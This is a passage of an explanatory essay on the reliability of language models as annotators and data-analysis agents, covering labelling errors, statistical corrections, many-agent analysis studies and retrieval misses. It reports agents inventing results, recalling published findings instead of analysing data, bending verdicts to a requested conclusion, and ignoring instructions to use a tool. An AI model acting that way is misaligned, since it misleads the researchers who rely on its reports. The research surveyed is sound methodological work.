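Picking the model that best matches human labels may not solve the problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalyses an education study in which pupils received lessons meant to improve their argumentative writing. With human scores, the lessons had an estimated effect of 0.44 on essays about social studies. Eight models scored the same essays. A model's correlation with the human scores did not reliably predict the size or direction of the error in its estimated effect. Correlation reflects how well a model ranks the essays overall,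 while the estimated effect depends on whether the model scores both groups of pupils by the same standard.

### How often the conclusion is wrong

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of large language model (LLM), prompt or settings, whether the researcher intended them or not. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

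They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including tweets, party manifestos and survey answers. For each task they had human labels and five to seven prompts. They took prompts from earlier work where they could and wrote the rest. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels in total. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and one with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. The temperature was always zero, so the study mainly measures systematic error. The table gives the results for the best and worst models, and for labels assigned at random.

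| Error | What happens | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | The model's labels give a significant difference, the human labels do not | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Type II | The human labels give a significant difference, the model's labels do not | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Type S | Both differences are significant but point in opposite directions | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | Half the sum of the three rates above | 31% | 50% | 53% |

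Random labels rarely produce a false finding, because they are unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o's labels produced false findings about three times as often as random labels. For some models and tasks, the model's labels also led to more wrong conclusions than human labels with the same overall amount of random error. Both results suggest that the models' mistakes were related to the groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was off by 41 per cent on average.

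The risk ranged from about 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some tasks involving political ideology or the framing of an issue. On one task, some labels scored 93 per cent on F1, a common measure of accuracy, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, and more detailed prompts made little difference on average, though an individual rewording could still matter. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, so a researcher who wanted a particular result could usually have found it.

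Part of the risk comes from the way Baumann and colleagues count errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, they record an error, although the two results are practically the same. False positives reached almost 70 per cent when the p-value from human labels was just above 0.05, but errors were also common far from the threshold. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Within the Llama family, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by 14 points, but going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only 5.

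### Whether the human labels are right

These studies judge models at least partly against human labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question that standard. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labeled them using the same written codebooks they gave to 13 models and to crowd workers. The three researchers did not discuss difficult cases. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on texts the researchers had also disagreed on, and a clearer codebook improved agreement among both models and people.

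Yang and colleagues may have found low agreement partly because the people who coded the original studies relied on training or discussions that never made it into the published rules, while a model receives only what is in the prompt. Nakamura and colleagues wrote their codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, which might have made the codebooks easier for models to follow. However, their main findings held for three studies with original codebooks.

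Agreement with humans still doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. Two human coders might disagree about 10 per cent of falls, equally by day and at night, while a model disagrees with each of them about 10 per cent of falls, nearly all at night. Only the model's labels would bias a comparison between day and night. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relation between how well humans agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions on it.

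Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts have no clear answer. They use disagreement between models to identify these texts and calculate bounds for the final estimate. In a simple version, if all models label 1,200 of the 4,000 falls "staffing" and disagree about another 200, the share lies between 30 and 35 per cent.

### Correcting the estimate with a hand-labelled sample

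In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue that a valid estimate requires combining the model's outputs with other data. The most direct way to do this is to label a random sample of the texts by hand, measure the model's average error on that sample, and subtract it from the result for the whole dataset. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning (DSL) build on this idea.

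Let Ŷ be the model's label for a text and Y the hand label, each 1 for "staffing" and 0 for anything else. With N texts in total and n in the hand-labelled sample, the corrected share is

corrected share = (sum of Ŷ over all N texts) / N + (sum of Y − Ŷ over the n sampled texts) / n

In the earlier example, there are 2,000 falls by day and 2,000 at night, the true share is 30 per cent in both groups, and the model's specificity is lower at night. The hospital picks 200 falls at random from each group and labels them by hand. If the samples reflect the error rates exactly, the model has wrongly added the staffing label to 14 of the daytime falls and missed it on 9. The average error is therefore 5 in 200, or 2.5 points, and the corrected share is 32.5 − 2.5 = 30 per cent. At night the model has wrongly added 21 labels and missed 9. The average error is 6 points, and the corrected share is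 36 − 6 = 30 per cent, which removes the false difference between day and night.

DSL extends this to regressions by giving every text a new value:

Ỹ = Ŷ + (R / π)(Y − Ŷ)

R is 1 if the text is in the hand-labelled sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the researcher selected it, which is 0.1 in the example. Texts outside the sample keep the model's label. If the model wrongly added the label to a sampled text, that text's new value is 1 − 10 = −9. Subtracting 10 offsets the roughly ten such mistakes expected in the whole dataset for each one found in the sample. The researcher then uses Ỹ in the regression instead of the model's labels. Since R / π equals 1 on average, the average of Ỹ over all possible samples is Y, however bad the model is.

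The researcher must know π, the probability of selection for hand labelling, for every text, and π must never be zero. Researchers can select difficult texts more often if they know the probabilities, but checking only the reports that look odd would give the others a probability of zero. The hand-labelled texts should not also be used to improve the prompt, since the model would then look better on them than on the rest. The hand labels must also be right, or at least reflect the reading the researcher wants. If two coders read the codebook differently, their labels will produce different corrected estimates.

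The correction makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the standard error of the difference between day and night rises from 1.5 points with the uncorrected labels to 3.7. The 400 hand labels alone would give a standard error of 4.6. To reach 3.7 without the model, the hospital would have to label about 600 falls by hand, so the model's 4,000 labels replace only about 200 hand labels.

Adding the model's labels can even make the estimate less precise. When n is small compared with N, the variance of the corrected share is roughly the variance of Y − Ŷ divided by n, while hand labels alone give the variance of Y divided by n. If only 5 per cent of falls had a staffing cause, a model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 would produce almost twice as many false alarms as there are real cases, and the basic correction would have about twice the variance of the hand labels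 alone. More elaborate methods avoid much of this loss by giving less weight to a poor model. One of them, confidence-driven inference, estimates the weight from the data and has people check more of the texts that the model probably got wrong.

Tests on real data confirm that DSL can correct estimates but also makes them less certain. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reanalyses a study in which uncorrected model labels reversed the sign of a coefficient for Republicans. With hand labels for 10 or 20 per cent of the texts, DSL brought the estimates close to the benchmark for every model tested. DSL also corrected the estimates in a second study, about political threats in news articles, but the added uncertainty could have changed which results were significant. Yang (2025) estimates that a worthwhile correction needs 600 to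 1,000 or more hand labels.

Baumann and colleagues found that using model labels without a correction, even when mixed with some hand labels, gave false positives in 30 to 38 per cent of cases. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 hand labels, and DSL also reduced it considerably. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixtures of model and hand labels. With 1,000 hand labels, using those labels alone gave the best results on average, though the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20 per cent. For a small study, it may therefore be simpler to use only a random sample labelled by hand.

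Whichever method researchers choose, others can check it only if they have the labels. Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and for the data and code published with them. Baumann and colleagues ask researchers to report every model, prompt and setting they tried, explain how they chose among them, and publish both the human and the model labels. With these labels, other researchers can rerun the statistical analysis even after the provider has retired the model. They can also label a new sample of the texts by hand to look for errors that the first sample missed.

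## When the model chooses and codes the analysis

Even with correct labels, the agent has to choose how to analyse the hospital's data. An analysis path is the sequence of these choices, from the raw data to the conclusion. The person who wrote the request may never learn which path the agent took.

The number of paths grows quickly because each new choice multiplies it. The table lists six choices for the hospital, each with a few reasonable options.

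| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to keep | All falls; only each patient's first fall | 2 |
| Length of a shift change | 30, 60 or 120 minutes | 3 |
| Reports without a time | Leave them out; estimate the time from other entries | 2 |
| What to count | Falls per hour; falls per patient on the ward | 2 |
| Adjustment for other factors | None; ward; ward and age; ward, age and medication | 4 |
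| Statistical test | Treat falls as independent; allow for similarities within a ward; allow for similarities within a day | 3 |

Together these give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 288 paths. Many would lead to nearly the same result, but sometimes a single choice determines the answer. Suppose the hospital has three shift changes a day, so the hours that follow them make up 12.5 per cent of the day. Of 4,000 falls, 600 (15 per cent) happened in those hours, which is nearly five standard errors above the expected share. But 120 of the 600 reports give the time as exactly 07:00, which may be the real time or the form's default when a nurse leaves the field blank. Without those reports the share is 480 out of 3,880, or 12.4 per cent, and the pattern disappears. One run might keep them and another might drop them, and the choice might not be reported in either answer.

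### Human teams with the same data

People also reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors an analysis adjusts for.

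Silberzahn and colleagues found that the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and the quality ratings other analysts gave their work did not readily explain the differences in their results. Disagreement between runs of a model is therefore not in itself a sign that the model analyses data badly. The important questions are where the runs diverge and whether the differences affect the conclusion.

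### How small differences in data preparation spread

Cui and Alexander also compared the runs in their New Brunswick experiment step by step. The model had to combine 12 yearly files containing 3,718 records, then mark reappointments, calculate the rates, fit the regression and draw a chart. In half of the 480 attempts, it received these five steps one at a time and wrote a script for each, while in the other half it received them all at once and wrote a single script. One of the six models, GPT-5-mini, could run only at its default temperature.

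Splitting the task into separate scripts made failure more likely, because one broken script stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with a single script but none with separate scripts, because it mishandled a file path at the second step each time. The scripts that ran nearly always produced tables with the right columns and plausible values, so the tables would have passed a format check.

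The results matched a human analyst's least often at the second and third steps, where the scripts marked reappointments and calculated the rates. The prompt defined a reappointment as a repeated combination of name, position and department, so a script that leaves out the 2013 file counts someone appointed in 2013 and again in 2016 as newly appointed in 2016. When a model's rates differed from the human analyst's, they were almost always lower.

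Missing department names, in about 56 records (1.5 per cent), caused another difference. A common Python tool for grouping data drops such rows unless the programmer changes a setting. If a script keeps them, they form an extra "department" that can add up to 12 points, one a year, to the regression. With about 17 departments a year, the regression otherwise has only about 200 points.

Choices like these are discrete, since a script either keeps the nameless records or drops them. Two such choices can produce at most four results, however many times the model runs. This would explain why the estimated slopes formed clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. Cui and Alexander interpret the clusters as a sign that the models followed a few distinct paths and that data preparation had a large effect.

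These differences rarely changed the conclusion, because most slopes were small compared with their standard errors. The human analysis found no significant relationship either. The few runs that did find one had all used a single script. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs consistent.

The models in this experiment wrote their code in one attempt and could not look at the output and revise the code. An agent can, so it should catch broken file paths. It is less likely to notice when a script runs without errors but counts too few reappointments.

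### Agents that all estimate the same quantity

Analysts can disagree because they calculate different things, for example an odds ratio and a difference in risk. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed this source of disagreement by telling every agent which quantity to estimate. They used three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and a long-running US election survey. With the survey, the agents tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Four models did the analyses, all at a temperature of 1, and the agents chose their own covariates, data cleaning and statistical methods.

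In pilot runs, some agents had reported invented results, and others had recalled the published findings about referees without analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had an AI auditor read the complete record of each run and reject those with serious methodological failures. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67 per cent) passed. The auditor rejected 18 per cent of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48 per cent of those by Qwen3 Coder. The auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have favoured analyses that resembled its own, though Sonnet may also have been the better analyst. In under 1 per cent of analyses, the agent's conclusion about the hypothesis contradicted the direction of its own estimate. The auditor did not reliably catch these errors, and Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a simple program.

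The runs that passed still disagreed. On the survey data, some estimates were negative and others positive. The agents had differed in how many covariates they used, which regression methods they chose, and how they calculated standard errors and combined election years. Even with the same instructions, the four models also reached "supported" at quite different rates on the football and programming data, although their rates were closer on the survey data.

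Bertran and colleagues also varied the agent's persona, the attitude described in its instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was probably true or probably false made a modest difference, but telling it to search for supporting results made a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most eager persona than with the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent was told to seek support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

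Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief was enough to make agents' results diverge. Their agents fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. Agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap grew with each round and widened again when they chose which model to report. This may be why the effect was stronger than in the study by Bertran and colleagues, whose agents did not have to work through a hundred alternatives. A long exploration gives a hint in the user's prompt more opportunities to influence the result. Reviewers could not easily detect this influence afterwards. An AI reviewer that saw summaries of the chosen analyses found no major error in 86 per cent of them.

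### Variation between models and within them

Gao and Xiao (2026) examined which choices produce the differences in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6, ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund. Each agent tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed, and estimated the average change per year. The design came from an earlier study of 164 human teams that took about 27 years' worth of work. The agent version took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

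For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95 per cent of the variance. Agents that used dollars found a typical rise of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. Among agents that made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points. Both results can be right, because the dollar value of trading depends on the share price, which rose over the period. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader of any one report would have had no reason to suspect that others found the opposite.

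One choice also dominated for the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Whether agents fitted a trend to the spread or to its logarithm explained 88 per cent of the variance in their estimates, although the estimates were close together. For price impact, or how far trades move the price, the choice of measure explained 62 per cent. For the other three hypotheses, no single choice explained more than 21 per cent.

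The two models tended to measure market efficiency differently. Of the 100 Sonnet agents, 87 used autocorrelation, which shows how well one price change predicts the next. All 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long periods. These figures imply that about 70 per cent of the variance in this choice lay between the models and 30 per cent among the Sonnet agents. Gao and Xiao conclude that much of the variation in the results also lay between models. The distributions of estimates differed significantly between the two models for all six hypotheses, but the choice of measure explained only 16 per cent of the variance in the efficiency estimates. Agents that used autocorrelation also differed on whether to ignore its sign, which moved the typical estimate from a fall of 0.6 per cent a year to a rise of 1.6 per cent.

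Repeated runs of one model can fail to show such choices. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 of the 35 that finished counted shares, and the range for trading volume shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. A researcher who used only Codex would have seen near agreement. Even the 150 Claude agents left out some approaches that humans used. They all fitted a trend with ordinary regression, while 58 per cent of the human teams had calculated relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the instructions may have contributed to this difference.

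Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would agree after discussion. Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. 42 per cent of agents changed a measure, but the range of estimates changed by less than 11 per cent for each of the six hypotheses. Overall, 28 per cent of the estimates moved towards the median and 36 per cent moved away.

Next, each agent read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised its work again. Among the agents that had used autocorrelation, 71 per cent switched to variance ratios, and within the measures on which agents converged, the range of estimates fell by 80 to 99 per cent. For trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, but 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches and attribute the convergence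 largely to imitation. Agreement between agents that have seen the same reports is therefore poor evidence that they have found the right method. In early trials without isolation, agents found and copied each other's output, so runs that share a folder may not be independent either.

### Choices that a fixed list overlooks

To compare paths, researchers usually list the expected choices and record which option each analysis took. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built the list from the analyses themselves. Their system uses language models to extract every analytical decision from the code, link it to the written report, and group decisions that answer the same question. They applied it to 204 of the football analyses from Bertran and colleagues, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 analyses by human teams from the original study.

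The system found 317 questions on which analyses could differ, most of which came up in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues call a question pivotal if it came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and its effective number of options was above 1.5, and 17 questions qualified. The effective number of options measures how evenly the analyses were split. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each option's share of the analyses. Two options with half the analyses each give 2, while a 90 to 10 split gives about 1.2.

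Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' decisions with a fixed list, but a third of 1,120 recorded decisions did not fit it. Of the questions that came up most often in ForkSCOPE, 60 per cent had no counterpart in the list. The missing questions included whether the agent had tried other specifications outside the code it delivered and whether it had switched off all software warnings.

From the text of the reports alone, the system could recover about 64 per cent of the decisions in the AI reports and 53 per cent in the human ones. A narrower count included only decisions that appeared in the code but were not mentioned in the text. These made up 7 to 9 per cent of decisions, but in one comparison the figure roughly doubled when a different model read the reports.

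Knowing the choices does not fully explain the results. Among the AI analyses, the method of calculating standard errors was most strongly associated with whether an agent declared the hypothesis supported. But when Balaji and colleagues tested a statistical model based on 36 of the questions on analyses not used to fit it, the model predicted 29 per cent of the variance in that verdict. Choices have explained even less of the variance in other studies. When 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy, the choices that the organisers had identified explained 2.6 per cent of the variance in the estimates.

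ForkSCOPE relies on language models, so its output varies too. On identical input, it found between 281 and 317 questions. All 40 questions that came up in more than ten analyses in one build also appeared in a second, independent build. The rare questions varied between builds, so the total of 317 is only approximate.

### What a precise protocol can remove

Some of this variation may come from vague requests. *One data set, many analysts* criticises the football study for asking a question that did not define the population of players or specify whether to adjust for the league, the player's position or the referee's experience. Two teams could therefore get different results and both be right, because they were answering different questions. If vagueness explained all of the variation, a sufficiently precise protocol would make all runs agree.

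In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published coefficients on immigration and social policy, and varied how much of the original material the agents received. When the agents had the original code, both reproduced every estimate exactly. When they had only the written methods, at most about 1 per cent of their estimates matched exactly, although 69 per cent of Claude Code's and 78 per cent of Codex's had the right sign and level of significance.

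Most of the inspected mismatches came from four choices about the sample that were specified in the original code but not mentioned in the published text. One was how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in one year's income data. An agent that treats it as a real income counts people who declined to answer among the richest in the survey. Such choices changed the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000.

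A written method can also be enough to reproduce a study's conclusion. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them deviate where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. This test covered only one method for one question, and the team's documentation may have been unusually complete.

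It helps to test the plan and its execution separately. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a research plan 30 times from the same document. The plans overlapped substantially but differed in some of the physical models and methods proposed, and the agent also found different literature in different runs. The experiment then held the plan fixed and compared the physical parameters the analyses produced. The hospital could likewise hold a protocol for falls fixed. Any differences that remain must come from gaps in the protocol or from how the agent carries it out.

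A protocol written in words cannot prevent mistakes in turning it into code. Cui and Alexander's prompts named the columns to sort by and defined a reappointment, yet the models matched the human analyst poorly at that step. A protocol also cannot settle questions its author did not foresee, such as those raised by the 07:00 entries in the hospital's data. The hospital could add a rule for each problem as it appears, but a protocol that settles every question is in effect a program and leaves the model no analytical choices.

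Agents also have to turn many estimates into one conclusion. In 20 runs on the immigration question, Claude Code produced between 14 and 107 estimates per run, averaging 53. Codex averaged 18. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared support rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while the estimates hardly changed. The agent left out its rule for reaching a verdict rather than softening it. A protocol can prevent this by stating the rule in advance and having an ordinary program apply it. The rule might be, for example, that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant.

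The hardest problem is choosing the protocol. Gao and Xiao had agents list and assess the reasonable ways of analysing ten published studies. For one study, which relied on random assignment, none of 180 versions of the analysis supported the published conclusion under the statistical test that the first model chose. A second model chose a different test, and 38 per cent of the versions it ran supported the conclusion. A protocol that prescribes either test will make the runs agree, but it will hide that the conclusion depends on the test. Similarly, if the hospital fixes the length of a shift change at 60 minutes, it can get the same answer every time without knowing whether 30 minutes would have given a different one.

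### Testing whether a written method is complete

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AIRepr*, propose a way to find gaps in a method before anyone relies on it. One model, the analyst, writes a workflow (a description of the steps) and code that carries it out. A second model, the inspector, receives the workflow with minimal context, such as the location of the data files, and writes its own code. The workflow W is reproducible if and only if

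C_A ≡ C_I

where C_A is the analyst's code, C_I is the inspector's code, and ≡ means that both produce the same result for the task. The two programs may look entirely different. This is a stricter test of the description than running the analyst's code again, which can succeed even if the description is wrong.

In the hospital's case, a workflow might state only that the analyst "compared falls after shift changes with falls at other times". One inspector could count falls in the 30 minutes after a shift change and another in the 60 minutes after, and the test would probably fail. If the workflow specified the length of this period and how to treat the 07:00 entries, an inspector would have a much better chance of getting the same figures.

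Zeng and colleagues tried this on 1,032 tasks from three collections of data-analysis problems, with five analyst models and three inspectors. Reproducible solutions were correct 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for irreproducible solutions whose code ran. Passing the test is therefore some evidence that a solution is correct. The difference may be partly because simple tasks are easier both to describe and to solve. Across the three collections, the models did best on both reproducibility and accuracy on the simplest tasks.

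On the hardest collection, two human analysts scored 66.5 per cent on both accuracy and reproducibility. One model, o3-mini, reached a higher reproducibility of 71.6 per cent, but no model got more than 36 per cent of the answers right. Reproducibility can exceed accuracy because an inspector can follow a clear description of the wrong method and get the same wrong answer. The models, which also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones would probably do better on both measures.

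About half of the irreproducible workflows left out a step or detail that was in the code. A third misdescribed what the code did, for example by naming a different statistical test, and the rest added steps or assumptions that were not in the code. Feedback from the inspector reduced all three problems. On the hardest collection, GPT-4o's reproducibility was 42.7 per cent with an ordinary prompt, 48.5 per cent when the prompt asked for a workflow that someone else could follow, and 58.6 per cent when the model could also revise its work after a failed check.

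## Findings the model misses without saying so

A silent miss is a record or pattern that is in the data but absent from the output, with no sign that it was left out. A colleague who reruns the hospital's analysis, or rebuilds it from a written workflow, checks only the findings in the report, so neither check will reveal a finding that the agent missed.

An omission is harder to check than a false claim because it gives the reader nothing to test. If falls are more common on Sundays and the report leaves this out, a ward manager would have to think of counting by weekday independently, along with every other comparison the agent might have missed. People who know the data well do notice some gaps, such as when a serious fall they remember is not in the list. But they mostly notice when something they already knew is missing, and the hospital wanted the analysis in order to learn something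 new.

Missing records and missing patterns cause different errors. If the agent never retrieves the reports from one ward, every rate it calculates for the whole hospital may be wrong. A missing pattern doesn't affect the other findings, and makes only statements that imply a complete list, such as "the main causes were", untrue.

### The same query, three times

To count misses, researchers need data in which they already know what there is to find. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) presents VirBench, a benchmark with known answers for retrieval, the first stage of an analysis. Agents had to answer 120 queries about 40 pathogens using NCBI Virus, a public website for searching viral genetic sequences from several databases. Each query names a virus and typically adds about six filters, such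 as host, place and date of collection, and sequence length. A diagnostics laboratory contributed 58 queries that its staff often used.

The researchers ran every query by hand on the website and recorded how many sequences matched. The correct answers range from 0 to 3,226, with a median of 22. All but three queries include a latest release date, so new uploads do not change the answer.

Six agents then attempted each query three times. An answer was correct only if the number matched exactly. Mean accuracy ranged from 16.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 91.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Exact matching is strict, since an answer of 265 sequences instead of 266 counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because an agent that misses one correct record and includes one wrong record still gets the right total.

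Luebbert, one of the researchers, describes a query about the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It asked for nearly complete virus sequences from human patients in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014. The correct number was 266. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same prompt three times and returned 106 sequences, then 15, then 5.

The team used each set to build a family tree of the virus and estimate the date of the samples' most recent common ancestor, which indicates when the outbreak began. The complete set gave January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the incomplete sets gave 1922, a date any virologist would reject. The set of 106 sequences, the largest of the three incomplete sets, was the most likely to mislead someone because it gave a plausible date, April 2014, despite containing no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic began.

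The missing sequences also affected the team's search for past mutations in the parts of the virus that two antibody drugs, maftivimab and MBP134, attach to. Sonnet 4's first set gave nearly the same results as the manual search. The second missed most of the mutated positions, and the third showed different ones. A researcher with only the second set might have concluded that the drugs' targets hardly vary.

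Claude Sonnet 4 was the oldest Claude model in the study, and newer ones did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 83.2 per cent. Nasri and colleagues also measured how stable the counts were over the three runs of a query:

stability = 1 / (1 + σ / μ)

Here μ is the mean of the three counts and σ their standard deviation. Identical counts give 1, and a standard deviation as large as the mean gives 0.5. Sonnet 4's counts for the Ebola query give less than 0.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.00 over all queries, even though about 31 of its 360 answers were wrong. Its errors must therefore have been nearly the same each time. Running a query three times would often have shown that something was wrong with Sonnet 4's answers, but when GPT-5.5 was wrong, it would usually have given the same wrong number all three times.

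### How records and patterns get lost

Many databases return large results in pages. The programming interface behind NCBI Virus returns up to 1,000 records at a time, so a program has to request more than 1,500 pages to download all 1.5 million influenza A records. If the connection fails at page 400, the program has 400,000 valid records in the right format, and the analysis can continue as if the download were complete. Nasri and colleagues found that agents often returned too few sequences, which is consistent with downloads that stopped early or pages that the agents failed to combine.

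Wrong filters can lose records or add them, and for some agents in VirBench adding was the more common error. Accuracy fell sharply once a query had more than three or four filters. Sometimes the server caused the error, because certain filters temporarily failed for certain viruses, including HIV-1. An agent may also select the answer set by its own criterion instead of the one in the instructions. This was the most common failure in *OmicsBench* (2026), which tested 12 models on 97 bioinformatics tasks, each divided into several steps within one session. All the models did worse on steps that built on their earlier answers. If the hospital asked about falls that needed treatment, an agent might select those that staff had marked "severe" and use the wrong selection in the rest of the analysis.

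A filter can also be correct and still miss records, because people enter the same fact in different places. One VirBench query was for influenza A sequences from Korea that met several other conditions. Three sequences qualified, but their location field was empty and their region field contained only "Asia". The country appeared in the name of the virus, "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)". An agent that searches the location field finds nothing, and this does not look like an error because zero is the right answer to some VirBench queries. In the hospital's system, the equivalent would be a fall that a nurse filed under "other" and described only in the notes.

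Some data reaches the agent's computer, but the model never reads it closely. Suppose the hospital's agent reads 50 of the 4,000 reports to decide which causes of falls to count. A cause that appears in 1 per cent of reports has a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of being absent from those 50, and the agent may then never look for it. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that agents completed standard bioinformatics analyses at high rates, but often chose files by superficial rules and did little to check their input. The fault can also lie in the software around the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a bug that cut off PDF files longer than 100 pages in the company's own test of document analysis, so models answered questions about documents they had only partly received. Scores rose significantly when Anthropic fixed the bug.

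Finally, an agent can output a pattern and not investigate it. It might print a table of falls by ward and weekday in which one ward has 31 falls on Sundays and about 14 on every other day, then move on to patients' ages. The numbers are in the log of the run but not in the report. This is the easiest kind of miss to find afterwards, if the hospital kept the log and someone reads it.

### A retrieval tool that returns the same records every time

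Nasri and colleagues worked with researchers at NCBI, the US agency that runs the website, to write a program called gget virus. The program is deterministic, meaning that it returns the same output for the same query and the same state of the database. The researchers also require the result to contain every matching record and no others, regardless of how the server divides it into pages. The agent only has to turn the request into a single command, and the program's code determines how it is carried out.

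The program first downloads brief descriptions of the records and has the server apply any filters the server supports. It applies the remaining filters on the user's computer and lists the records that pass. If a filter depends on more detailed information, such as whether a sequence contains a certain protein, the program fetches that information for the listed records and shortens the list again. It then downloads the sequences for only the records that remain. For SARS-CoV-2 sequences released in 2025 that contain the surface protein, this reduced the data from 284 gigabytes to 3.8 gigabytes.

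The program also deals with the causes of misses described above. For influenza A and SARS-CoV-2, it uses ready-made bulk downloads instead of requesting thousands of pages. When a batch fails, it retries with a different batch size. When the server rejects a filter, it removes the filter from the request and applies it locally. Its location filter checks the location, the region and the name of the virus, so it can find the three Korean sequences. It also writes a summary of the query that lists the number of records at each stage of filtering and any failed requests, so a researcher can check whether a download failed.

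The researchers repeated the whole test after telling the agents to use the tool. Biomni is a biomedical agent, run here on Claude Sonnet 4, and Edison Analysis is another research agent.

| Agent | Accuracy on its own | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
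| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

With the tool, the oldest Claude model did slightly better than GPT-5.5 did without it. In one of its 360 unassisted runs, GPT-5.5 found gget virus by itself, and that run produced its only correct answer in three attempts at the query.

Most of the remaining errors happened after the tool had run. Agents made mistakes when they filtered correct results a second time, or they processed only part of a large file. Where possible, it is therefore safer to have an ordinary program pass the tool's output to the next step than to have the agent handle it again. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro did not use the tool, although it was instructed to.

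The researchers took the correct answers from the NCBI Virus website and designed gget virus to copy the website's filters. High accuracy therefore means agreement with the website, even where its records have wrong dates or places. The same team built the benchmark and the tool, and one member works at Anthropic. HPI, the German institute where the study's first author works, says that Anthropic and OpenAI provided tokens for the experiments. None of this is likely to explain the rise from 17 to 93 per cent, but a test by another group on another database would show how far the result generalises.

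Luebbert expects that agents may soon handle such databases well without the tool. She argues that a fixed tool would still be cheaper and easier to audit than an agent that works out how to retrieve the data each time. The hospital could do the same with a short program that exports every report from every ward and compares the number of records with the total in the system.

Such a tool is possible only because each query has a defined answer. Nobody can write a deterministic program that returns every interesting pattern, so for the later stages researchers have to measure how often a model finds the patterns that are there.

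### Problems that a model solves only some of the time

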